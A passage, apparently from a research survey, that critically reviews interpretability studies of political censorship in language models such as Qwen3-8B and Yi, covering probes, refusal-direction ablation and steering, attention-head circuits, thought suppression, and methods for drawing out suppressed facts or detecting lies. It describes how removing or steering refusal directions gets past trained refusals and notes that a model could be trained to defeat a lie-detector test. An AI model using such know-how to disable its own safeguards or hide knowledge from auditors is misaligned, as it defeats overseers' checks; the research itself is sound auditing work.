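An auditor who saw only the probe scores could not tell which of these models repeats the party's account. A likely explanation is that any model trained on a large part of the web is exposed to text about subjects that are taboo in China, and can learn to group those subjects without being trained to censor them.

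Reviewers classed most of Phi-4-mini's replies as evasive, so it is not a clear example of a model that recognises a topic and then answers freely. Frank notes that it refused only sharply worded prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Chinese models that refused also did so when simply asked what happened at Tiananmen Square. He infers that Phi-4-mini was reacting to the tone, as ordinary safety training might teach it to do.

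Frank's preferred example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. It refused none of the political prompts in English and one in 16 (6.2 percent) in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi detects political content but its developer never trained it to act on what it detects. If so, detection and routing are separate, because Yi has the first without the second.

The evidence for both halves of this conclusion is weak. Frank reports no held-out score for Yi, which leaves only the probe's accuracy on its training prompts, and his own controls show that this is uninformative. Yi probably does recognise the topics, because all eight models he tested properly did, but he has not shown it.

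He also gives no official-line score for Yi, so the model could be uncensored or could repeat the government's account without refusing, as Qwen3.5 does.

Frank also makes a geometric argument, based on the cosine between the direction for political sensitivity and the direction for harmful requests. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Yi it never exceeded 0.06, so the two directions were almost unrelated. But the same was true of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, which do censor, so a low cosine can't show that Yi doesn't.

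Frank first estimated the cosine for Yi at 0.83, using eight pairs of safety prompts. With 120 pairs, the estimate fell to 0.06. He now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions.

Another of his measurements, the stability of the political direction, seems to follow behaviour more closely than probe accuracy does. He resampled his 24 sensitive prompts and 24 controls with replacement 1,000 times and recomputed the direction each time. The new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original in Qwen3-8B from layer 12 onwards and in both Qwen3.5 models, compared with 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4-mini and 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4.

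Frank suggests that a model develops a well-defined direction when it learns during post-training to treat these topics specially. This fits the five models, but three of them come from the same company and may share a stable direction for some other reason. Measuring Yi the same way and grading its answers would be a good test of the idea.

### Recognising a topic and taking a side

A probe for political opinion can show that a model recognises a view without showing that the model holds it, just as a person can identify a socialist pamphlet without being a socialist. Researchers have mostly developed these probes for American politics.

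*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of eight open-weight models to distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning statements, which GPT-4o had written about 970 news headlines. Average accuracy was 92 to 96 percent on statements held out of training. The labels describe the statements the model read, so high accuracy shows that the model represents which way a statement leans, regardless of how its own answers lean. The paper describes the probes as detecting a model's internal political opinions, which this result does not establish.

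In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to write a statement in the voice of each of 552 American politicians and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative that politician's voting record was. The probes were trained on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For the best head in Llama-2-7b-chat, the probe's ranking of the politicians had a correlation of 0.854 with the ranking by voting record, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

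With randomly permuted scores, the correlation was about 0.15, probably because this model has 1,024 heads and the best of so many will do fairly well by chance. Picking the best layer after the fact has the same effect. The permutation control shows how much of the result here chance could explain.

Kim and colleagues then asked the models to write in the style of 400 American news outlets, without retraining the probes. The probes' predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. This is a harder test than a new topic of the same kind, and the result makes it much less likely that the probes had just learned facts about individual politicians.

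They also ran a probe over essays as a model wrote them. In an essay on immigration, it gave liberal readings where the model set out the arguments in favour and conservative readings where it set out the arguments against. So the reading followed the view the model was describing at that moment. In a censorship audit, such a probe could respond to the party's position whether the model endorses it or reports it critically.

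A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the party of the politician behind each of 190,491 tweets, and it was right 64.4 percent of the time. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945, which means it ranks a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet in the correct order 94.5 percent of the time. Memorising cannot explain the result, because there are far more tweets than the 4,096 entries in an activation.

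Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show. That is plausible, but accuracy and AUC are different measures. Some of the gap may also come from the probe's training on a large set of labelled tweets, since the model was given only the question.

### Entangled concepts

A label such as "right-leaning" or "politically sensitive" can cover several concepts that a model represents together. Hu and colleagues split left and right into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for state authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation had dropped to −0.17. An auditor working at the earlier layer could easily mistake one vector for the other.

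Hu and colleagues also found that a probe trained on a single left-right axis did well on statements like those in its training set but was less accurate on questions from political quizzes. Separate probes for the four dimensions stayed accurate. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) calls for more research into how social dimensions interact inside models.

Frank's label has the same weakness, since it groups protests, ethnic minorities and a banned religious movement together. The held-out test shows that these topics have something in common, but an auditor would need separate probes to find out whether it is criticism of the party, state violence or just a connection to China.

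Some designs separate the topic from the stance more directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) trained one copy of a model to lean left on a topic and another to lean right, then compared the activity of individual neurons as both copies wrote about that topic. Because the topic was the same, recognising it could not account for the difference. The paper used this comparison to look for neurons that affect a model's stance on all topics and others that affect its stance on only one.

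*Clash of Languages* (2026) builds a scale for each model from that model's own writing. The model argues for a position, argues against it and then writes about it neutrally, all in the same language, and a probe places the neutral text between the two extremes. The neutral text's place on the scale varied more between prompting languages than between models, by a median factor of 3.4. Applied to Taiwan or Xinjiang, this method could show whether a model's neutral account moves towards the official one when prompted in Chinese, but not who or what caused the shift.

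### Four grades of evidence

Frank proposes that anyone who claims a model "encodes" a concept should state how strong the evidence is, and he distinguishes four grades.

The weakest claim is separability, which means that a probe can tell the two groups of training prompts apart. When there are far fewer prompts than entries in an activation, a probe can separate any two groups, including random ones.

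The next grade of evidence is generalisation, where the probe classifies a topic that was left out of its training. This is good evidence that the model represents something the topics have in common. The evidence for the eight models with held-out scores reaches this grade, but the published evidence for Yi does not. As Phi-4-mini shows, generalisation is still weak evidence of how a model will answer.

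Causal intervention means changing the activations along a probe's direction and checking whether the answers change. In a small trial with eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts about gender, Frank found a direction that separated the two groups, but removing it did not affect the model's behaviour. A model can therefore contain a detectable signal that has no measurable effect on what it writes.

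The highest grade is failure analysis, which means examining what the model writes after the intervention. If the model stops refusing and gives a correct account, the direction probably controlled only the refusal. If it names the wrong event, as Qwen3-8B did, the direction probably also carried information about the event.

The grades in this ranking may not all concern the same direction. Frank trains his probes with ridge regression but intervenes on the difference between two averages, and the two methods can give quite different results. In Tam's study, the difference between the party averages at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the trained probe at the same layer. A strong probe score therefore does not guarantee that the averaged direction captures the same concept. An auditor can check this by using the averaged direction to classify the held-out topics before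 intervening on it.

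## Whether recognition changes the answer: interventions on activations

A probe can read political sensitivity from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it when answering. To test whether the signal affects the answer, researchers change the activations as the model runs and see whether its reply changes. They usually take a direction from the difference between two average activations, then remove it or add more of it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats such difference-based methods as representative of the field.

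### What an ablation measures

In the example from the first section, subtracting the controls' average activation from that of the sensitive prompts, and scaling the result to length one, gave the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Ablation, h′ = h − (h · v) v, then turned the activation (2, 6) into (−1.6, 1.2). Whether the reply changes depends on what the later layers use. If they produce a refusal whenever the score along v is above 4, ablation removes the refusal by lowering the score from 6 to 0. If they instead rely on a direction at right angles to v, such as u = (−0.8, 0.6), the model still refuses, because the score along u is 2 both before and after ablation. This can happen even if a probe along v classified every prompt correctly.

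Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction to refuse, while steering tests whether adding more of that direction is enough to cause a refusal. The results can differ when a model has two separate directions that can each trigger a refusal, because it may keep refusing after an auditor removes one of them.

Any change to the activations can disturb a model, so the auditor also has to remove unrelated directions and compare the effects. Someone has to read the replies too, because a model that has stopped refusing may be giving an accurate account, the official line or nonsense.

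A failed intervention is hard to interpret. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) reports that none of 30 combinations of layer and steering strength recovered any of five test facts in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without post-training. The facts may have been missing from the model, or they may have been present but not recoverable with that steering vector.

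### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues) introduced the idea that a single direction in a model's activations could control refusal. Removing this direction made models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, according to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The result was attractive for censorship audits because, if one direction controlled refusal, an auditor could find it and check whether political questions activated it.

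Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later used optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that control refusal. They found several, as well as what they call concept cones. A cone contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions, and all of these mixtures control refusal. The direction an auditor gets by subtracting average activations may therefore be one of infinitely many that would work.

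Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Later layers combine what earlier ones have written, so removing one direction can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the low cosine between the political and safety directions in Qwen3-8B. Frank takes the low cosine as a sign that the model keeps the two kinds of refusal separate, but he also suggests that removing the safety direction affects the model's political censorship.

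Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, including incomplete questions and requests for things a language model cannot do. In Google's Gemma 2, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including ordinary ones. The model refused in different ways, citing a policy with some directions and asking for missing information with others.

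If an auditor adds a "political" direction and the model starts refusing, this does not show that the direction has anything to do with politics. Ablating directions distinguished them better than adding them did. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety-refusal direction, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of prompts in the sets of incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests.

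*Minionese* (2026) found refusal in different languages to be effectively one-dimensional. An auditor may therefore be able to use an English-derived direction in Chinese, though political refusals would need to be tested separately.

### A refusal score as a measure of censorship

Sorting prompts into sensitive and harmless ones in advance assumes that the auditor knows what the model will censor. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, sorted prompts by what the model did with them. They sampled several possible openings of the reply to each prompt and computed a refusal score:

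refusal(x) = Σ p(r | x) f(r)

Here x is the prompt, r is an opening and p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes r. The function f(r) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. A model that refuses with probability 0.7, complies with probability 0.2 and is unclear the rest of the time scores 0.5.

The averages then weight each prompt by its score, so firm refusals influence the direction more than doubtful ones. Cyberey and Evans also measure activations from a neutral reference point o, the average activation for prompts that the model might either refuse or answer. A new prompt with activation h has a reading of (h − o) · v. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and o is (2.5, 3), the activation (2, 6) has a reading of 2.1, on the refusal side of neutral.

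The reference point also gives a more sensible target for an intervention. Plain ablation sets the score along v to zero, which has no special meaning. In the example from the first section, the controls averaged 1.4, so an ablated activation scores lower than a typical harmless question. Cyberey and Evans first move the activation to the neutral point, then push it towards refusal or compliance.

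The researchers found that the readings correlated fairly well with the models' refusal scores, and they suggest using the readings to detect and measure censorship. An auditor could take a reading before the model writes anything. This method has two weaknesses for detecting political censorship. The researchers built the vector from general requests that a safety-trained model should or should not fulfil, so a high reading means that the model is leaning towards a refusal, whatever the reason. They also identified refusals by matching stock phrases, so an answer that repeats the official line, which contains no such phrase, would count as compliance.

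### Models that skip their reasoning

Cyberey and Evans found a second form of censorship in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on many politically sensitive prompts they left the reasoning section empty. The researchers call this "thought suppression" and counted how often it happened on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese authorities would probably object to and on 500 harmless ones.

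| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning, harmless prompts | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning but did not refuse, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3% | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 2% | 75% | 32% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 2% | 75% | 44% | 33% |

Between 95 and 99 percent of the refusals had an empty reasoning section. The last column is more useful to an auditor because it covers prompts that a count of refusals would miss. The models' answers to these prompts often followed the government's position closely, and the subject was often China's sovereignty. The prompts that the models refused outright tended to concern controversial historical events or criticism of political leaders.

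The harmless prompts were general instructions, so the table does not show how often the models skip their reasoning on political questions about other countries. Some of the sensitive prompts also came from a collection of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which probably raises the rates.

An auditor can discover this pattern without access to activations, since anyone can see an empty reasoning section, but access allows a finer measurement. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the probability that the model would close the section immediately minus the probability that it would start to reason, and used these scores to build a thought-suppression vector for the 7-billion-parameter model. Readings along this vector tracked the scores more closely than readings along the refusal vector tracked refusals. Cyberey and Evans attribute the difference to a cleaner signal, because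 one token shows whether the model will reason, while estimating refusal takes sampling and phrase matching.

When steered away from thought suppression, this model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square incident is a taboo subject, including political suppression and government censorship. The model therefore had some information that its normal reply left out.

Their example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model upheld the One-China principle. At a moderate strength, it reasoned at length and acknowledged that the matter was complex, and at a higher strength it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. Because the answer changed with the strength, an auditor can't treat any one of the three as the model's real position. The last answer also required a strength of 1.5, outside the researchers' intended range of −1 to 1. Strong enough steering may create a position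 instead of uncovering one. Factual claims are easier to assess because an auditor can check them against a source outside the model.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

*Refusal Steering*, by researchers at Multiverse Computing, used a second language model instead of phrase matching to identify refusals. This judge model read five answers to each prompt and also counted official-line answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, so the 92 percent refusal rate of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model includes replies that look like answers. In the most successful setting, steering lowered the rate to 24 percent. The drop covers more than stock apologies, but it doesn't show that the steered answers were accurate.

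The paper also changes how to compute the direction. Besides subtracting averages, it takes into account how much the activations of answered prompts vary among themselves:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (s − c)

In this formula, s and c are the average activations for refused and answered prompts, Σ describes how activations vary among the answered prompts, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the difference between the averages is (3, 4), and the answered prompts have a variance of 1 in the first entry and 4 in the second. If we ignore λ, the formula divides each entry by its variance and gives (3, 1). The second entry gets less weight because it varies a lot even among prompts the model answers.

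The best method depended on the prompts. With sensitive and ordinary questions about China, subtracting the averages lowered the refusal rate to 33 percent. With a broader set that also included mathematics, programming and conversation, the same method lowered it only to 59 percent. A version that combined the formula above with weighting by refusal score worked better with the broad set, where it reached 24 percent, than with the narrow one, where it reached 47 percent. An automatic search chose the layers and strength for each setting, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor who had tried only one method on one set of prompts could have badly misjudged how much of the censorship depends on a direction.

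The direction was not specific to China either. When the researchers pushed the Qwen model towards refusal, it also declined more questions about politics elsewhere, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Its refusal rate on these questions rose from 25 percent to almost 50 percent with little effect on general prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest effect on them. When they pushed the model hard enough to refuse every political question, it also refused most other requests. The direction seems to combine something about politics with a general tendency to refuse, much as one would expect from Joad and colleagues' work.

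The setting that lowered political refusals to 24 percent also lowered the model's score on an engineering test from 77 to 68 percent, so the intervention is probably changing more than a censorship rule.

*Refusal Steering* also argues that refusal is not confined to one direction, because its vector spreads over many entries of the activation and the ten largest make up only 1.9 percent of the total magnitude. This doesn't follow, because any single vector is one direction, whether it has two sizeable entries, like (0.6, 0.8), or thousands. The evidence for several refusal directions comes from the work on cones, which tested whether different vectors each had an effect.

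### Frank's ablations and his counts

Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity in Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. He reports that this removed the censorship in all four and that all but Qwen3-8B then gave accurate answers, but his counts support a much weaker conclusion.

For the other three models, he pooled the replies into sets of 32, and people classified them. The table gives his percentages as numbers of replies. The last column shows a comparison in which he instead removed the direction for ordinary safety refusals.

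| Reply | No intervention | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made up or confused | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9 to 53.1 percent) after the political direction was removed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models already answered accurately about half the time, so most of the accurate answers afterwards are not evidence that the intervention uncovered anything. Four replies were still evasive. Removing the safety direction instead left 25 replies at least partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction, so the small improvement may not be specific to politics.

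Frank's results for refusals have a similar problem. To check that the effect was specific, he also removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as a random direction, each at six layers in five models. The table gives the number of refusals before any intervention and the largest change caused by removing any of these unrelated directions.

| Model | Prompts | Refusals before | Largest change from an unrelated direction |
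|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

This is a useful control for Qwen3-8B, because 17 refusals are enough for a real effect to be visible. The last three models had only two to five refusals to remove. In Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-7B, intervening on an unrelated direction changed at least as many replies as the model had refused. Frank says that only one reply changed in Phi-4-mini, but in his figures refusals rise from three to seven.

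Frank writes that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. For Qwen3-8B, the result depends on which direction he removed. Removing one built only from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. Removing one built from prompts on all eight of his topics only lowered the refusal rate on the larger set from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent, leaving about 13 of the 17 refusals. He calls this a drop of about 4 points, though his figures differ by about 5.

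This is a serious limitation for an audit meant to produce a single measurement of political censorship. The held-out probes showed that the topics share something, but the shared part accounts for few of the refusals. Qwen3-8B may have learned to refuse questions about Tiananmen in particular, or the average over eight topics may be too imprecise to capture what they share.

The Tiananmen result also needs confirming, because four of the eight test prompts had been used to choose the strength of the intervention. Frank repeated the experiment with two new Tiananmen prompts and eight broader ones, and concluded that the problem was resolved. But the model had refused none of those ten prompts before the ablation, so there were no refusals to remove. At two of the six layers, it refused one prompt after the ablation that it had answered before.

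Frank's ablations are mainly evidence about refusals, although official-line answers were far more common in his Chinese-language tests. He reports that removing an unrelated direction left the number of official-line answers unchanged, at 29 out of 64 replies, but he gives no matching count for the political direction. His results therefore leave open whether the political direction also makes a model repeat the government's account. *How Alignment Routes*, which Frank also wrote, describes the earlier findings more modestly and says that the ablation changed how three of the four models responded.

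### Why Qwen3-8B named Pearl Harbor

After ablation, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but got the history wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Frank says that 72 percent of the replies contained a wrong event or date, but in his breakdown of 96 replies, 39 percent named the wrong event and 20 percent the wrong date, a total of 59 percent. The higher figure seems to include the 14 percent that strayed from the subject entirely. Another 19 percent were incoherent, and only one reply was accurate.

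Frank's explanation is that the direction contains facts about the event as well as the instruction to censor it. Removing the signal for "this is about Tiananmen" would then also remove the information that the event took place in China in 1989 and involved student protesters. He calls this entanglement and thinks the other three models store the facts and the instruction separately.

A simpler explanation is that the direction may mostly represent whether a question is about China, since he constructed it by contrasting questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with questions about subjects elsewhere. Removing it makes the activation more like that of a question about another country, and the model might well then come up with Pearl Harbor.

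This is more likely because Frank intervened at 2 to 20 times the strength of plain removal. The 96 replies come from the whole range, including the highest strength, at which he says the model became less coherent.

The disruption caused by removing a direction can't alone explain why the model named wrong events. When Frank removed the safety direction from the same model, none of 48 replies named a wrong event, so it matters which direction he removed. But none of those replies were fully accurate either; 35 percent were refusals, 23 percent were evasive and 13 percent were partly factual. These figures are hard to reconcile with his suggestion that removing the safety direction also removes political censorship in Qwen3-8B.

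A later experiment suggests that a gentler method may avoid the problem. *How Alignment Routes* subtracted a fixed multiple of the political direction from Qwen3-8B's activations, then repeated the test with progressively larger multiples. Refusals fell steadily from all eight Tiananmen prompts to none. AI judges found that evasive or factual answers could replace them. Human annotators checked a sample and found the judges about 97 percent accurate on whether Qwen had refused, but nobody has validated the judges' finer categories. The refusal result also rests almost entirely on one subject, since Tiananmen accounted for eight of the model's nine refusals.

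An auditor could separate the two explanations by building a new direction from both sensitive and uncontroversial questions about Chinese history, then removing it at a strength of 1. If the model stopped refusing and got the facts right, Frank's choice of controls or strength probably caused the original errors. If it still named the wrong events, entanglement would be more plausible. Asking the altered model for the dates of ordinary events in China would also help.

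The auditor should also count errors before the intervention. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong even without an intervention. Qwen3-8B refused every prompt about Tiananmen before the intervention, so there is no baseline error rate to compare with the altered replies. An altered reply that mentions Pearl Harbor is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know what happened in Beijing.

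### From directions to attention heads

Finding a direction does not show which parts of the network write it or act on it. Frank's ablations worked best about 40 to 65 percent of the way through the layers, after the topic had become readable. He suggests that the model recognises the topic first, selects a response in the middle layers and can no longer easily be diverted from it by the late ones. In *Refusal Steering*, the reading that best matched refusals came from layer 42, deep in the network. The models differ, which may explain this, but a decision may also be easiest to read after the model has made it, when changing it would have less effect.

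*How Alignment Routes*, from April 2026, looks for the individual attention heads involved. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads in total. The most obvious method, ranking heads by how much each adds directly to the probability of a refusal, favours heads near the end of the network that carry out a decision made earlier.

Frank therefore also swapped activations between prompts. He took the opening of the model's ordinary answer to a control question and measured how likely the model was to write it after that question and after the matching sensitive question. It was less likely after the sensitive question. He then replaced a single head's activation on the sensitive question with its activation on the control question and measured how much of the difference this removed. He also made the reverse swap and measured how much of the difference it reproduced.

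One head in layer 17 had the strongest combined result. Replacing its activation closed 1.13 percent of the gap, and the reverse swap opened 0.34 percent. None of 10,000 random simulations matched the combined result, so the effect is probably real, but very small. Frank applied the test to only ten heads, which he had chosen with an earlier screen, so one of the others could have a stronger effect.

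Other evidence suggests a role for this head. It attends mainly to the politically relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls. When Frank disabled it, five of the six later heads he examined contributed less to a refusal. He calls it a gate and the later heads amplifiers. The gate ranked only 292nd by direct contribution to the output, so the simpler method would have missed it.

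The word "gate" suggests more control than the experiments establish. The paper describes the head as a trigger that depends on the later layers. It tests whether disabling the head changes quantities inside the network and the probability of a given text, but not whether it changes what Qwen3-8B writes about Tiananmen. Feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, account for about 23 percent of the direct contribution to refusal, and the paper does not break them down further.

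Larger models may be harder to audit in this way. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, with sizes up to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, intervening on the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. If larger models spread the computation over more heads, an auditor would have to test groups of heads, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

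The work above concerns refusals, but Qwen3.5 refuses almost nothing and instead gives official-line answers. A May 2026 study of Qwen3.5-9B, published on the blog of the independent researcher @BtwIUseSystemd, is therefore closer to the current problem. In another blog post, *The Neurons That Decide What to Lie About*, Herm-an (2026) describes the main finding as a circuit with two halves and three directions that can be switched off cleanly. Herm-an concludes that the developer added the censorship on top of knowledge the model already had, partly because the version without post-training can answer the questions.

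Three directions would fit the evidence that no single mechanism controls refusal, and might mean that recognising a subject and choosing the official account are separate steps. But intervening on Qwen3-8B also seemed to turn off censorship cleanly as long as Frank counted only refusals. The equivalent check for Qwen3.5 is whether the intervention replaces official-line answers with accurate ones on subjects not used to find the directions, while the model still answers ordinary questions about China correctly.

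## Whether the model knows what it denies

If a model writes that Uyghurs in Xinjiang practise their religion without restriction, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may be ignorant, meaning it never learned what happened and wrote something plausible. It may be making a sincere error because it learned the government's account as fact from its training data. Its knowledge may be suppressed, meaning its weights contain the facts but post-training keeps them out of the answer. Or it may be lying, which requires it to represent the statement as false while writing it.

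Suppression and lying are easy to confuse. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained by its developer to claim that the sky is green. The model may treat the claim as true, or it may produce it as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sign that it is false. The model isn't lying in either case. Censorship training could create a similar reflex, so a model might contain the facts about Xinjiang and deny them without lying. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the four explanations.

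| Explanation | Can an auditor draw out the facts some other way? | Does the model judge its own answer to be wrong? | Do its activations mark the answer as false while it writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Only by chance | No |
| Sincere error | At most as a claim made by others | No | No |
| Suppressed knowledge | Yes | Often | Not necessarily |
| Lie | Yes | Often | Yes |

Real cases can fall between these rows because the web contains both the official account and its refutations, and a model may have learned both.

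*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic technique, to distinguish models that don't know an answer from models that conceal it. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Dingeto uses multiple-choice questions and a direction in the model's internal representations that separates right from wrong options on questions the model normally gets right. The option furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises. When eight models were told to answer wrongly, the method still found the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 percent on questions they did not know and 25 percent for guessing.

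Dingeto did not test political questions, but an auditor could ask which statue the protesters raised in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and list the Goddess of Democracy among other plausible monuments. If the government has its own answer to a question, adding that answer to the options would also help detect a sincere error. Dingeto warns that a developer could train a model to defeat the test.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

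The main evidence on political subjects comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which Casademunt and colleagues published in March 2026. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including COVID, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in Chinese custody. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another OpenAI model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

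A refusal scored 50 out of 100, so questions that drew falsehoods were more likely to make the list than questions that Qwen3 refused to answer. The researchers explain in a blog post of the same title that they wanted questions the model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes correctly, because they were studying honesty, not how to get past refusals. The rates below therefore don't show how often Qwen misleads an ordinary user.

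To get reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 broke the answers into single claims, a smaller model merged the duplicates, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each claim was correct. The researchers kept claims that passed this check and appeared at least three times in the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question.

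Two censored models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then answered every question ten times. Gemini scored each answer that was not a refusal from 0 to 100 for honesty and marked every reference fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted. In the pooled results, a fact counts as recovered if more of the ten answers state it than contradict it, even if most leave it out.

### Drawing out the facts

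The researchers tried several ways to get the models to state more of the facts. For honesty training, they used conversations in which an assistant may have misled a user, who then asks whether the previous reply was honest. They trained the models only on an honest reply to that question. None of these conversations concerned the censored subjects. The table gives percentages of the reference facts, pooled over ten answers.

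| Method | Smaller model: recovered | Smaller model: contradicted | Larger model: recovered | Larger model: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26.5 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 22.2 |
| Honesty training | 73.2 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 16.6 |
| Truthful answers to other questions placed in the prompt | 49.7 | 37.9 | 85.9 | 8.3 |
| Continuing a document instead of a chat | 60.9 | 22.1 | 85.1 | 7.5 |
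| Refusal direction removed from the weights | 42.5 | 38.0 | 85.7 | 9.0 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 39.5 | 37.0 | 84.9 | 9.9 |

Honesty training raised the smaller model's share of recovered facts from about 26 to 73 percent. The training data did not contain these facts, so they must already have been in the weights. Qwen3-32B wrote the replies in that data, so the facts can't have come from an American model either. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of what the smaller model left out or denied.

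It is less clear that the model became more honest in general. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but not when a DeepSeek model had written the answers. The researchers suggest that further training may undo the censorship, or that the original Alpaca answers may move a model towards non-Chinese values, but in either case the facts did not come from the training data.

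A more serious concern is that the model may be guessing. Honesty training teaches it to admit that an earlier answer was misleading. If someone then asks how China treated a dissident's relatives, the model might guess that they were harassed without knowing anything about the case. It could hardly guess that Charter 08, the manifesto Liu helped to draft, was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. But the results do not separate facts that are easy to guess from facts like this one. An auditor could add questions about invented events and false accusations, then count how many the trained model affirms.

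The fact count also misses some errors. In one published transcript about the treatment of Liu's family, an altered Qwen3-32B was credited with nine facts and marked as having no contradictions, although it got his wife's name wrong. Its honesty score of 20 out of 100 did reflect the error. No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted at least one reference fact in 37 percent of its individual answers.

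Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models. Putting truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt raised the share of recovered facts from 26 to 92 percent in DeepSeek-R1, from 41 to 87 percent in MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40 to 67 percent in Qwen3.5-397B. This method needs no access to activations or weights, and in Qwen3-32B it did as well as steering or removing the refusal direction. Without an intervention, Qwen3-32B gave 45 percent of the facts in an average answer and 69 percent across ten answers, so asking repeatedly is already a fair test of what it has learned.

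### Stored facts and accepted facts

Recovering a fact from a model doesn't show that the model treats it as true. When a model continues a document that introduces an unbiased source, it may be predicting what such a source would write. It could represent the official account as fact and conflicting accounts as claims made by foreign critics, in which case its denials would be closer to sincere error than to suppression.

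Comparisons of a model before and after post-training provide some evidence against this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that the two versions of Qwen2.5 differ most on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, which suggests that post-training changed how the model handles them.

Defining a model's beliefs is harder. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a language model can adopt characters with opposite beliefs, such as a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist. The paper therefore defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition works for a model playing a flat-earther but not for a censored model, whose default assistant gives the official line. An auditor needs some other sign of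 what the censored model treats as true.

### Falsehood probes and self-grading

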